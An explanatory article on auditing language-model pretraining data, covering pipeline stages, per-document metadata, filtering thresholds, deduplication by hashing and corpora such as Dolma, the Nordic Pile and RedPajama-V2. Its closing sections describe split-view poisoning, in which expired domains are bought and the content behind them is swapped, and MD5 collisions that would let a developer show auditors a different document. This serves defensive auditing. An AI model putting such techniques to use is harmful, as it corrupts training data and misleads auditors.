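# Auditing pretraining data: document-level metadata, provenance and reproducible data pipelines

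## What happens to a document before a model is trained on it?

A language model learns to predict text from examples. Its first and largest set of examples is the pretraining corpus, which is made up of documents such as web pages, scientific papers and source code files. A data pipeline, an ordered series of software steps, collects the raw material, extracts the text, discards most of it and blends the rest. An audit of pretraining data is an attempt to find out afterwards what went into the corpus and why, and it depends heavily on records made while the pipeline ran. Document-level metadata is the information kept with a single document, such as its web address, length, language and scores. Provenance is the record of where the document came from, on what terms, and what the software did to it.

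### From web page to tokens

The usual raw material is the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that copies web pages in bulk and lets anyone download them. Its home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, reports a total of over 300 billion pages. Common Crawl publishes the archive in dated snapshots. The newest covers two weeks of crawling and holds 2.20 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes (about 420 terabytes) before compression, according to *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

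Each snapshot comes in several file types, described in Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024). WARC files hold the HTML exactly as the server sent it, along with the technical headers of the exchange. WAT files hold metadata computed from the WARC, such as the links on the page. WET files hold only the extracted plain text. In the November 2026 snapshot, the compressed WARC files take up 87.78 tebibytes and the WET files 6.03.

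Common Crawl's *Get Started* includes sample records for the English Wikipedia article on Saturn. The WARC record documents the page's origin well. It opens with the address, the time of capture to the second, the server's IP address, a unique record ID and a hash, which is a short code computed from the content. The WET sample for the same address, from an earlier capture, includes the ID of the raw record behind it and a language label, "eng". Its text opens with the page title, followed by the site's menus ("Jump to content", "Main menu", "Contact us", "Donate"). The crawler stops reading a page at 5 mebibytes, up from 1 before March 2025, so some very long documents lose their endings before any pipeline processes them.

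The leftover menus are one reason many projects now extract their own text from the WARC instead of using the ready-made WET text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared the WET text with the output of two extraction programs, resiliparse and trafilatura, applying the same quality filters to all three. Both programs beat the WET text by at least 2.5 points on CORE, a combined score over a set of language tasks. Well-known earlier corpora, including C4, RedPajama and the first version of Dolma, had used WET. The developers of the Turkish model *MoganBert-TR* (2026) avoided it because of the menu residue. These differences complicate auditing, because two corpora can list the same address from the same snapshot but contain different text for it.

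Normalisation comes next and removes differences that carry no meaning. *PashtoCorp* (2026), a 1.25-billion-word Pashto corpus, uses it to find duplicates. Its pipeline lowercases each text, standardises the spaces and hashes the result, so two pages that differ only in spacing count as copies. This deduplication step removed 356,943 documents, 11.1% of those that reached it.

Then the pipeline guesses the language, usually with a small classifier. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built and released openly. Ai2 kept only pages with an English score of at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of the data by size.

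Scoring attaches further numbers, called quality signals, to a document, and filtering removes text based on them. Many of the rules are crude. Soldaini and colleagues borrowed one from C4 that deletes any paragraph without closing punctuation, and it marked 22.73% of all characters for removal. They also trained classifiers to score sentences for hateful and sexual content, and tried two cut-offs. Deleting every sentence above 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9% of the content and generally gave better models, while deleting only those above 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3%. They chose 0.4 because the lower cut-off would have left them with less text than they wanted. That choice determined whether roughly a quarter of the content was kept, and no reader could recover the reason for it from the finished corpus. Soldaini and colleagues are wary of the word "quality" because they think such filters select text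 by criteria that are "inherently ideological".

Processing may also change pages that pass the filters. Dolma's software removed pages with more than five email addresses, phone numbers or IP addresses in total, and replaced these with placeholders in the remaining pages.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact deduplication catches identical documents, usually by comparing hashes, and fuzzy deduplication catches near-copies, usually with MinHash. Ai2's later corpus, Dolma 3, went through both. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models Ai2 trained on it, states that 67% of the web documents that reached exact deduplication were exact duplicates. The pipeline kept the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-copies. A surviving document therefore has the address and date of the most recently crawled copy, and the text may have first appeared elsewhere.

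The remaining documents form the data pool. Developers sample from it to create the data mix used for training, which can look quite different. Ai2 sorted its web pool into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, then trained many tiny models on different blends to predict which blend would work best. Code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, so the average code file appears about three times. Web text fell from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. A document in the pool may therefore have been used in training several times or not at all.

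The last step is tokenisation, in which a tokeniser cuts the text into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and gives each a number. Meta's Llama tokeniser turns Dolma's 2,318 billion words into 3,059 billion tokens, and a different tokeniser would produce a different count. The model trains on the resulting sequence of numbers, which doesn't include the Saturn page's address, date or hash. Those survive only if somebody stored them separately.

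Not every project runs the steps in this order. Soldaini and colleagues removed duplicate URLs and duplicate documents before filtering, because that left fewer documents to process. Ai2 filtered first for Dolma 3. These differences make published removal rates hard to compare, since each step's rate depends on which documents the earlier steps removed.

### How much text survives

Dolma shrank from about 200 terabytes of raw text to 11 terabytes. The final dataset contains 4.367 billion documents from six kinds of source, including 3.734 billion web pages. Its curators estimate that running the project's filtering software over the full 200 terabytes would take about five days on one large cloud machine.

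*Olmo 3* gives the document counts for Dolma 3's web pages step by step:

| Stage | Web documents | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pages from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removal of identical documents | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
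| In the training mix, repeats included | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a much smaller project with a different source, kept a similar share of its data. It started with 3.44 billion entries from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, and kept 148 million, or 4.3%. Losing about 96% of the raw documents therefore seems to be normal, and much of the loss is harmless duplication. But a table of counts does not show which step removed a particular page, or whether it should have.

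### Documentation of a dataset and records about a document

Counts like these are part of documenting a whole dataset, which has a longer history than keeping records about each document. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a short form for language data with headings such as the language variety, the people who produced the text and the reasons for choosing it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a longer questionnaire on why a dataset exists, how its makers collected and processed it, and who maintains it, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2021. Both forms are still in use, though they don't always suit the data. In the data statement for *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), the entry for speaker demographics is "Unknown", because a web crawl gives no way to find out who wrote the text.

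The datasheet for the Pile is a good test of how useful datasheets can be. The Pile is an 825-gibibyte corpus of 211 million documents from 22 sources, released at the start of 2021 by the volunteer research group EleutherAI. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answered the standard question about copyright with unusual candour, saying that one component, Books3, "is almost entirely comprised of copyrighted works". They also reported that Books3 contains 196,640 books and is a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. An auditor can therefore learn that the corpus contains copyrighted books, about how many, and where they came from, but not which books they are. The sheet has no list of titles, and the compilers had stripped metadata from the text, so a novelist looking for a particular novel has to obtain the corpus and search it.

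Some of the other answers are weaker. Biderman and colleagues wrote "Not applicable" when asked whether individuals could be identified from the data, although the corpus contains half a million emails of Enron employees. The date of a source is still a placeholder in two places.

*TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem more systematically, though in audio and video datasets rather than text corpora. It checked the documentation of 114 datasets containing human voices against 143 indicators and found that only a few covered consent, privacy or harmful content. It also notes that a "yes" on an indicator means only that the documentation mentions something, not that the dataset lives up to it. The same is true of any datasheet, and checking whether a dataset matches its documentation takes evidence from the data.

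Records about each document can supply some of that evidence, if the pipeline keeps them. In *Institutional Books*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) complain that pipelines made for web text filter aggressively and sometimes discard useful metadata. In their own corpus of 983,003 digitised library volumes, they marked duplicate paragraphs instead of removing them, and labelled each paragraph with its language. Users can therefore inspect the text before deciding what to remove.

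### Who wants the records

Developers want records of filtering decisions for debugging. Soldaini and colleagues were surprised to find that their quality, content and duplicate filters overlapped very little in the text they removed, so the removals added up. They could not have seen this from totals alone, without knowing which passages each filter had marked. Developers also need such records in post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for that stage that logs every decision about every sample, with a reason for each rejection.

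Researchers want to connect a model's abilities to the text it was trained on. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, from August 2026, describes a team that traced a model's social reasoning to its training data and found that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence. Such work needs both an open corpus and an open model.

In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body of US publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). The publishers want Common Crawl to stop crawling their content and to remove their protected material from its existing datasets. A similar demand about a corpus built from those datasets can be met only if the documents still carry their URLs. Regulators have also begun to require summaries of training data.

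A log that helps an engineer fix a filter could also help a plaintiff in a copyright lawsuit. In *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) note that developers commonly cite the threat of such lawsuits as a reason for disclosing less about their data.

### What "reproducible" can mean

Many of these projects describe their data as reproducible, and the word covers three separate aims.

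Rebuilding a corpus means producing the same set of documents again from the raw sources. In practice people settle for less. Baack and colleagues call a dataset "replicable" if an independent party could produce a substantially similar one, even if it isn't identical. They also point out that if authors can withdraw their work at any time, nobody can keep working with a verifiably identical dataset, a conflict that better engineering will not remove.

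Repeating a training run requires feeding the model the same tokens in the same order, so the final set of documents is not enough. Even Ai2, which is among the most open developers, describes its released training mixes as "reconstructions" of the data it sampled during training. They include all the tokens the models trained on and every document that contributed at least one. This identifies which documents the models saw, but a set of documents does not determine their order in training.

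The loosest form of reproducibility requires only that a model trained on the rebuilt data behave like the original. RedPajama's first version, for instance, was an attempt to reproduce the training data of LLaMA, which Meta had described but not released. Developers can judge such an effort by whether the resulting models score about the same on benchmarks, and that is good enough for many research questions. It doesn't help a novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book, because two models can score alike after training on different books. Nor does it help an engineer who wants to know why training went wrong at a particular step and needs the exact batch of text used in that step.

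## What do projects record about each document, and why keep it?

Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues (2023), in *The Nordic Pile*, described a corpus for training language models in Danish, Icelandic, Norwegian and Swedish, with English making up about 40% of the text. They collected 1.5 terabytes, mostly from existing datasets, and kept 1.2. Their pipeline has seven steps: normalisation, metrics, quality filtering, exact deduplication, language segmentation, fuzzy deduplication and merging. The metrics step records six fields for every document: its language, as assigned by a classifier; its character, byte, word and sentence counts; and its MD5 hash, which exact deduplication uses later.

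Öhman and colleagues add the fields mainly because later steps need them, and also to help with analysis. The pipeline uses the language field to drop documents outside the five languages, and later to split the corpus by language so that fuzzy deduplication, which needs a lot of memory, can handle one language at a time. It uses the character count to enforce a minimum length and the word count to limit offensive words. No filter in the paper uses the byte or sentence counts, so those two seem to be there only for analysis.

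This record takes up little space. The 32-character hashes for all 659 million documents in the final corpus total about 21 gigabytes, less than 2% of the corpus's size.

The next step is quality filtering. The paper reports 16 filters but describes only 15. Each has a simple criterion, and when a document fails one, the software notes the failure in the document's metadata and the pipeline removes the document. The filters vary with the kind of text. The pipeline applies 14 to web pages from Common Crawl but only two to source code, since a working program would fail most tests designed for prose.

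Öhman and colleagues used these notes to chart how much data each filter had marked for removal. Much of it had failed the filters against repetitive text or the stop-word filter, which looks for common words such as "the" and "to". As with Dolma's filters, the totals don't show how much the filters overlap. Suppose the stop-word filter marks 100 documents, a repetition filter marks 80, and 60 documents fail both. Together the two filters remove 120 documents, and switching off the stop-word filter would bring back only 40. Counting those 40 requires a list of the filters each document failed.

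Counts by source are useful too. Over the whole pipeline, a scrape of Swedish websites shrank from 13.68 million documents to 0.9 million, while a collection of medical papers went from 18.62 million to 18.21 million. The large drop in the Swedish scrape would make an engineer want to look at what the scraper had collected.

All of this was for internal use. The failure notes are for documents removed from the final corpus, and Öhman and colleagues concluded that European law did not allow them to share even the final corpus. Outsiders have the paper, its charts and the source code.

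### A worked example

Take a one-line web page from an invented café:

> Café Luna, Malmö. Fresh bread today. Open Monday to Friday, closed Sunday.

Its record in the Nordic Pile would look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Language | English, if the classifier gets it right |
| Characters | 74, including spaces and punctuation |
| Bytes | 76, because "é" and "ö" take two bytes each |
| Words | 12 |
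| Sentences | 3 |
| MD5 hash | 32 hexadecimal digits (a job for a computer) |

Three of the filters for web text are easy to apply by hand. We assume that the list of stop words includes "to" but none of the other eleven words on the page.

| Filter | Criterion for keeping the page | This page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document length | More than 50 characters | 74 | Pass |
| Mean word length | Between 2 and 10 characters | 58 letters ÷ 12 words = 4.8 | Pass |
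| Stop words | At least 2, making up at least 10% of all words | 1 stop word, or 8.3% | Fail |

The pipeline would delete the page. If the owner had written "Open from Monday to Friday, closed on Sunday", the page would tell customers the same thing, but it would pass because three of its 14 words (21%) would be stop words. The rule exists because real prose contains many stop words, while menus, tag lists and keyword spam contain few. It probably removes far more junk than useful pages, but because it measures writing style, it also removes useful pages that are terse.

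An engineer can use the failure note to find every page that only the stop-word rule rejected, and read a hundred of them. Without the note, the engineer couldn't tell whether the café's page was missing because of that rule, the crawler, the language classifier or deduplication.

The numbers in these criteria are judgement calls. Öhman and colleagues used the same thresholds for all their languages, mostly because they lacked the resources to tune them for each one, and chose values that "seemed overall suitable". *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024) reports a minimum of 200 characters for a German-led project to train models in the major European languages. Both versions of the café page would be too short for that project.

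### Measuring the text or recording its origin

The OpenGPT-X pipeline stores a different kind of record. For each document from a curated dataset, such as Wikipedia or a collection of court rulings, it keeps the text and six fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `docid` | The corpus, the language, the file number and the document's number within that file |
| `url` | The web address, if there is one |
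| `title` | The title, if there is one |
| `download_date` | The day of the download |
| `language` | A two- or three-letter code, or "xx" for source code |
| `language_score` | The language classifier's confidence, up to 1.0 |

Four of these concern where the text came from, whereas the Nordic Pile's six fields all derive from the text itself. An auditor who has a URL and a download date can look for the original page in a web archive and compare it with the text in the corpus. A character count and a hash let the auditor check whether two copies of the corpus contain the same text, but not find out who published it. The Nordic Pile did have URLs for some documents, since one of its filters checks URLs against a blocklist, skipping any document whose source supplied none.

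The language score shows why a number is worth keeping along with the label. Brandizzi and colleagues removed documents that scored below 0.5 and examined what kinds of text these were. Some documents mixed languages, and others were full of stray characters from a bad file conversion. Some were in closely related languages, such as Croatian and Serbo-Croatian, which the classifier struggled to tell apart. The rest were in languages with little training data, which the classifier had misidentified. A bad conversion is a good reason to drop a document, but the classifier's own weakness is a poor one, and it affects the languages with the least text to spare. Brandizzi and colleagues found that filtering their web data removed a disproportionate amount of Estonian and Croatian text.

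Both pipelines delete data as they run, so a developer who later wants a looser threshold has to return to an earlier copy. Brandizzi and colleagues prepared for this by saving the output of every step. They warn that this uses extra storage, which "needs to be carefully managed", a plausible concern for a project that started from 703 terabytes of raw web text.

### Storing scores apart from the text

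Ai2 dealt with the problem by separating scoring from deletion. Its overview of the toolkit behind Dolma lists four steps. First, programs called taggers attach properties to stretches of text, such as a language or a toxicity score. Deduplication, which is optional, comes next. A program called the mixer then removes text according to the scores, so nobody has to choose a threshold before that step. Finally, the tokeniser runs.

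Ai2's *Data Format* puts the text in a folder called "documents" and the scores in a folder called "attributes", with a subfolder for each tagger. Every score file has the same number of rows as the matching text file, in the same order, and each row repeats the document's ID. The developers separated the scores from the text because they expected to revise their toxicity classifier several times and didn't want a new copy of the whole dataset after each revision. They can replace one subfolder of scores without changing the text.

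A score can apply to part of a document. Ai2's example is a text of 540 characters in which a language tagger gives characters 0 to 300 a score of 0.9 for English, and characters 300 to 540 a score of 0.3. A developer who wants paragraphs that score at least 0.5 keeps the first 300 characters. One who sets the threshold at 0.25 keeps everything. A third might judge the document as a whole, by averaging the scores in proportion to length:

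(300 × 0.9 + 240 × 0.3) ÷ 540 = 0.63

That is above 0.5, so the whole document stays, including the paragraph that the first developer removed. All three developers can use the same stored scores. If the pipeline had stored only the first developer's result, the other two would have to start again.

Ai2's system depends on each document's ID staying the same across versions of the dataset, so document 12345 in the raw data is still document 12345 in every later release. People can then trace a document in any version back to its source, and Ai2 can keep a blocklist of documents to leave out, for example because they contain test questions or because somebody has asked for their removal. Ai2 (2023) explained in Dolma's datasheet that users can also match IDs against Common Crawl's WARC files to recover the original HTML. The OpenGPT-X `docid` seems more fragile because it is built from a document's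 position in a file. If someone regenerated the file without one of its documents, every later document would get a new number unless the project had frozen the old ones.

### Publishing the scores: RedPajama-V2

*RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) took the approach further by letting users decide what to filter out. Its dataset, RedPajama-V2, contains 113 billion web documents in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, from 84 Common Crawl snapshots. The dataset keeps low-quality text and includes 46 quality signals that users can filter by.

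Weber and colleagues present these as 46 measures for each document, but the files with the signals cover only part of the pool. Before computing them, they ran the text through an existing pipeline, CCNet, which uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia to measure each document's perplexity. Perplexity is lower the better the model predicts the text, and CCNet uses it to sort documents into a head, a middle and a tail. The full set of signals is available for the 32.8 billion documents in the head and middle, but not for the 80.5 billion in the tail, which resemble Wikipedia least.

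Many of the signals are counts and fractions, for example the share of stop words, the share of lines that end in an ellipsis, or the share of the text made up of repeated phrases. Others come from trained models, such as a classifier's estimate of how likely a page is to be the kind Wikipedia cites. Another is an importance weight, the logarithm of p/q, where p is the probability of the text under a simple word model trained on, say, books, and q is its probability under a model trained on the raw web. A positive value means the text looks more like a book than like an average web page.

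Recording both a document's similarity to Wikipedia and the results of rule-based filters is useful because the two pick out different documents. When Soldaini and colleagues used CCNet to sort Dolma's content by similarity to Wikipedia, 21.9% fell in the most similar band, 28.5% in the middle band and 49.6% in the lowest. They expected their rule-based filters to remove more from the lowest band, but the filters left these proportions unchanged.

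Weber and colleagues store each signal as Ai2 does, with a start position, an end position and a score, so users can recreate older filtering rules. For text in the style of C4, the web corpus Google built in 2019, a user drops every line that lacks closing punctuation or contains the word "javascript", then every document with curly brackets, placeholder text ("lorem ipsum") or words from a blocklist. RedPajama-V2 has a signal for each of these rules. A user who finds the blocklist too broad can ignore that signal and keep the other rules, which is impossible with the finished C4.

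Weber and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they call datasets such as C4 "special cases" of RedPajama-V2. A user can get C4-style text from RedPajama-V2, but not C4 itself, because CCNet removed repeated lines before the team computed the quality signals. The record keeps each document's original length and number of lines, so a user can see how much was removed but can't recover the missing lines.

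### Do the signals help?

To find out, Weber and colleagues filtered the pool in different ways and trained the same small model on each version. In the main series, they trained models with 468 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 100 billion tokens of text. The table gives five results. The benchmark score is an average over ten language tasks, and random guessing would score about 26. Paloma is a test collection of text from many fields, and lower perplexity on it is better.

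| Training text | Average benchmark score | Perplexity on Paloma |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-V2, one snapshot, unfiltered | 36.4 | 31.1 |
| Same snapshot, fuzzy deduplication and C4 rules | 36.8 | 56.9 |
| Same snapshot, fuzzy deduplication and full Gopher rules | 37.6 | 34.5 |
| C4 | 35.8 | 39.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 37.9 | 32.8 |

The Gopher rules, which come from DeepMind's 2021 Gopher model, filter documents by length, symbols, stop words and repetition. Users of RedPajama-V2 can apply these rules using precomputed scores and get within 0.3 points of RefinedWeb, a strong, heavily filtered web corpus made for the Falcon models.

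These results are weaker evidence for the filters than they look, because both filtered versions had also gone through fuzzy deduplication and the unfiltered one had not. No model in the series was trained on text with fuzzy deduplication alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rules. The paper's table also has no error bars. The choice of snapshots made a bigger difference than the C4 rules did. Applying the same rules and deduplication to nine snapshots instead of one gave a score of 35.3, lower than the score for the unfiltered text. Weber and colleagues' averages for this model size all lie between 35.3 and 37.9, although they write that different filters can lead to "wildly different model performance".

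On Paloma, however, the unfiltered text produced the best perplexity of the whole series, and the C4 rules nearly doubled it. Weber and colleagues think this is at least partly because Paloma covers a wide range of fields. A filter that keeps only tidy paragraphs may help a model with exam-style questions but make it worse at predicting other kinds of text. Quality therefore depends on what the model is for, which is a good reason to publish scores and let users decide what to filter.

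In a second series, Weber and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Text filtered with the full Gopher rules scored 50.0, and text filtered with only the natural-language rules scored 47.9. RefinedWeb scored 52.0, a wider lead than it had with the small models. The full rules again did better, and the difference of about two points is more convincing than the fractions of a point in the first series. Weber and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that even these models were small by 2024 standards.

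Keeping everything takes a lot of storage. Weber and colleagues report that their RedPajama-V2 dataset occupies 270 terabytes, compared with 4.5 for a version of Dolma and 0.3 for C4. A university group may not have room for it. The layout helps somewhat, because the text, the signals and the lists of duplicates are in separate files, divided by snapshot, language and perplexity band. Someone checking how the German pages of one website scored can download the German signal files, which include each document's URL and domain, without downloading any text.

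Recomputing scores also takes a lot of processor time. Brandizzi and colleagues estimated that filtering one Common Crawl snapshot took 763 processor-hours on average, and they processed 60 snapshots. If ten teams want to try different thresholds, one team can compute the scores and share them, with much less processing than if each computed its own. In practice, teams do revisit their filtering decisions, as Ai2 expected to do with its toxicity classifier, though for a team that never will, the scores are only more files to maintain.

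### A score needs the name and version of its tool

A language score of 0.7 means little unless the reader knows which program produced it. Brandizzi and colleagues list the minimum English scores for several well-known corpora: 0.99 for C4, 0.65 for FineWeb and 0.5 for Dolma. C4 used a program called langdetect and the other two used fastText. There is no reason to assume that the two programs' scores are on the same scale, so C4's higher threshold doesn't necessarily mean that its filter was stricter.

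Ai2 puts the tagger's version in the name of the score. For example, one language attribute has a name that includes "ft_lang_id_en_paragraph_with_doc_score_v2", which identifies the second version of a fastText tagger for English that works on paragraphs. Brandizzi and colleagues write that they store the version of the whole pipeline in the metadata, although the document format they publish has no field for it.

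A version number doesn't record every processing step. The Swedish forum Familjeliv entered the Nordic Pile after the main deduplication, so Öhman and colleagues deduplicated it separately. They also did some extra filtering after finding errors during tokenisation and training. In an appendix, they list such departures from the standard process and call most of them negligible. They may well be right, but anyone who reran version 1 of the software on the same sources would get a slightly different corpus.

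The same problem affects the text itself, which varies with the extraction program. For FinePDFs, a corpus it built in 2025 from PDF files found on the web, Hugging Face lists 22 fields besides the text. One of them, `extractor`, names the program that extracted the text. Others hold educational-value scores from the first and second versions of a classifier, so users can compare the versions document by document. The remaining fields include whether the file was cut off, how well the text recognition seems to have worked, and where each page ends.

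FinePDFs needs the extractor field because it used two very different programs. Freeburg (2026) explains in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that Docling handled PDFs with embedded text, while RolmOCR, a model that reads images of pages, handled scans. FineData, the Hugging Face team behind the corpus, would have preferred to use models like RolmOCR for everything, but said on a discussion page for the corpus that such models, though better, were "incredibly expensive". Provenance records can also contain mistakes. In the same reply, the team noticed that the two programs' labels were swapped and promised to fix them. The discussion was about how many files each method had kept, so anyone who had trusted the labels would have credited each program with the other's results.

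Freeburg argues that the choice of extractor changes the training text more than developers realise, and tests this by measuring formatting. The test splits a corpus into stretches of 8,192 tokens and measures the share that contain no heading marks, list markers or similar symbols. That share was 88.9% in C4 and 15.3% in a part of Dolma 3 that Ai2 had converted from PDFs with a page-reading model. The comparison is rough because it covers only documents of at least 8,192 tokens, and few of C4's are that long. Still, most long documents in the PDF text have their structure marked. No dataset's documentation had reported this kind of measurement before.

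Two teams could report the same extractor and version and still end up with different text if their settings differ. Freeburg points out that trafilatura, a popular extractor for web pages, always marks lists but marks headings only if the user asks for formatted output. Freeburg therefore proposes that every corpus record the extractor and its version, the settings that affect formatting, whether a page-reading model was involved, and the output format. Even in Freeburg's own survey of corpora, seven of the ten published rows can't be fully reproduced because they came from a run that saved no output file.

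### Labels for topic, quality and harm

Recent corpora attach more judgements to each document. Freeburg mentions propella-1, a 2026 project that labelled three billion documents from four existing corpora with 18 properties each. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller corpus of 24 billion tokens with unusually rich labels. Several large language models graded a sample of documents, and the team then trained a much smaller model (0.3 billion parameters) to imitate the grades with less compute. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.4 or below counts as low quality and 0.7 or above as high. A separate label marks whether the content is time-sensitive, since exchange rates, for example, go out of date faster than geometry. The software also links each document to the three closest of 403 topics.

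With such labels, developers can pull out all high-quality documents on one subject without searching the text again. But the quality score in CORTEX is hard to interpret because it combines accuracy, reasoning, writing style, harmful content and more into one number. When a document scores 0.38, nobody can tell from the score whether it was false, clumsy or offensive, whereas anyone could check why the café page failed the stop-word filter by counting. Brandizzi and colleagues raise this objection to scores from language models in general. They add that running such models over a whole corpus is expensive, and that the models' licences may restrict commercial use of the results. They recommend giving priority to signals that anyone can trace to a feature of the text, perhaps combined with a model's judgement. That seems sensible for an audit, though a traceable signal can still give the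 wrong result, as the stop-word filter did for the café page.

Gan and colleagues also score individual sentences. Their software deletes those below a threshold and joins the rest, so a document in the finished corpus may skip from one argument to another that was originally two sentences later. The finished document's score doesn't show what was deleted, so anyone who wants to know needs the original text or a record of the deletions.

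Several projects flag documents that might be harmful. RedPajama-V2 counts matches with a list of obscene words, and records whether the page's domain appears on a French university's blocklist and in which category. The OpenGPT-X pipeline uses a language model trained on adult websites. Low perplexity under this model means that the text resembles those sites, so the pipeline drops documents that score below 5.

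Opinions on how far to go with such filters differ between projects, and sometimes within one. Öhman and colleagues write that they did not filter potentially controversial text because doing so would limit the uses of the resulting models. Yet web pages in their Nordic Pile had to pass a filter for flagged words, each with a weight between 0 and 1. The weights on a page had to add up to less than a hundredth of its word count, so a 200-word page had to stay below 2. Each page also had to have fewer than four flagged words in total. A frank page of medical advice could fail that test, and people could find this out only from the failure note.

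These flags all mainly target offensive or sexual text, not dangerous technical knowledge. A laboratory protocol for growing a pathogen contains no obscene words and looks nothing like an adult website, so it would pass all these filters, and a classifier for educational value might rate it highly. A developer who wants to keep such material out of a model needs a classifier trained to recognise it. In a layout like Ai2's, that classifier's scores would go in another folder beside the text. Researchers could then train one model with the flagged documents and another without them to measure the filter's effect.

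## How do hashes identify documents and find copies?

The MD5 field in the Nordic Pile's records works as a fingerprint of the text. MD5 is a hash function that always gives the same 128-bit code for the same text. Even a tiny change to the text gives an unrelated code, so the codes can't show that two texts are nearly the same. For example, the MD5 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" is `9e107d9d372bb6826bd81d3542a419d6`, but adding a full stop changes it to `e4d909c290d0fb1ca068ffaddf22cbd0`.

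Öhman and colleagues use these codes for exact deduplication. Their program checks each document's hash in turn against a set of the hashes found so far. If the hash is new, the program adds it to the set and keeps the document. Otherwise, it marks the document as a duplicate for later analysis and removes it. Each document needs only one look-up, whereas comparing every pair of documents in a corpus the size of the finished Nordic Pile (659 million documents) would take about 217 quadrillion comparisons.

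Fuzzy deduplication would also find most of the identical documents, but it takes much more computation, so Ai2 and Öhman et al. both remove exact copies first.

### One page, several hashes

A hash identifies a sequence of bytes, and the same visible text can correspond to several sequences. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, allows "é" to be stored as a single character or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look the same on screen but have different hashes. Pipelines therefore convert text to one of Unicode's several standard forms before hashing it.

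The Nordic Pile uses a form called NFC, and Brandizzi and colleagues chose one called NFKC for OpenGPT-X. Both convert the two versions of "é" to the single-character one. But NFC keeps the ligature "ﬁ", a single character that some typeset documents use in place of "f" and "i", while NFKC replaces it with the two letters. A page that spells "ﬁnal" with the ligature would therefore have a different hash in the Nordic Pile than after OpenGPT-X's processing.

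Öhman and colleagues preferred NFC because it doesn't destroy information. NFKC can, for example by turning "10²" into "102", which would introduce an error into a maths lesson. But merging more variants often helps to find duplicates. A pipeline can get both advantages by hashing a heavily normalised copy and storing the original text, as long as it documents the normalisation.

A document's hash also depends on the stage at which the pipeline computes it. Weber and colleagues mention in a footnote that they looked for exact duplicates in RedPajama-V2 using hashes of Common Crawl's WET text, before the CCNet software removed repeated lines. Pages that became identical only after that cleaning are therefore still in the dataset and missing from its list of duplicates. Ai2 computed its hashes for Dolma 3 during filtering and later cut repeated passages out of the documents, so the early hash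 of a trimmed document no longer matches its final text. An auditor who hashes a document from the finished corpus and looks it up in a list made at an earlier stage may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the document was never there. A published hash is useful to outsiders only if it comes with the name of the hash function, the normalisation and the stage.

### Accidental and deliberate collisions

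There are more possible texts than hashes, so two different texts can have the same hash, which is called a collision. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that a deduplication program that compares hashes finds every exact match, but a collision may cause it to remove a document that has no duplicate.

The expected number of accidental collisions is easy to estimate. Among n different documents there are about n²/2 pairs. With a hash of b bits, each pair has a chance of 1 in 2^b of colliding. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

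n² ÷ 2^(b+1)

With 64-bit hashes, about 350 pairs of different documents among the 113 billion in RedPajama-V2 would share a hash by chance. With 128-bit hashes, the expected number of such pairs is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so in practice there would be none. The longer hashes would take up 1.8 terabytes instead of 0.9.

Losing 350 documents out of 113 billion wouldn't affect a model. An auditor checking for a single text could also rely on the 64-bit hashes, because only about one in 160 million texts that aren't in the corpus would match a hash by chance. But an auditor who checks a billion such texts should expect about six false matches.

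These estimates assume that nobody is trying to cause a collision. Since 2004, cryptographers have known how to construct two different inputs with the same MD5 hash. In 2024, the cryptographer Marc Stevens published two 72-character strings of letters and digits that differ in a single character and have the same MD5 hash. This poses little threat to deduplication, because an attacker who puts two colliding pages on the web only gets one of them removed.

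When a hash serves as evidence, a dishonest developer could prepare two different documents with the same hash (a collision), train a model on one and show an auditor the other. Developers should therefore have to use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found a collision. Schemes that combine the hashes of a whole corpus into one short code need such a function too.

### Pages that change after indexing

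Some datasets consist of web addresses, and users have to download the content themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) examines an attack on such datasets, mainly ones that pair the address of an image with a caption. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and put a different image at the old address. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because users download different content from what the dataset's compilers saw. It found that for many popular datasets an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control "a modest fraction of the entire dataset", though nobody seemed to be doing so at the time.

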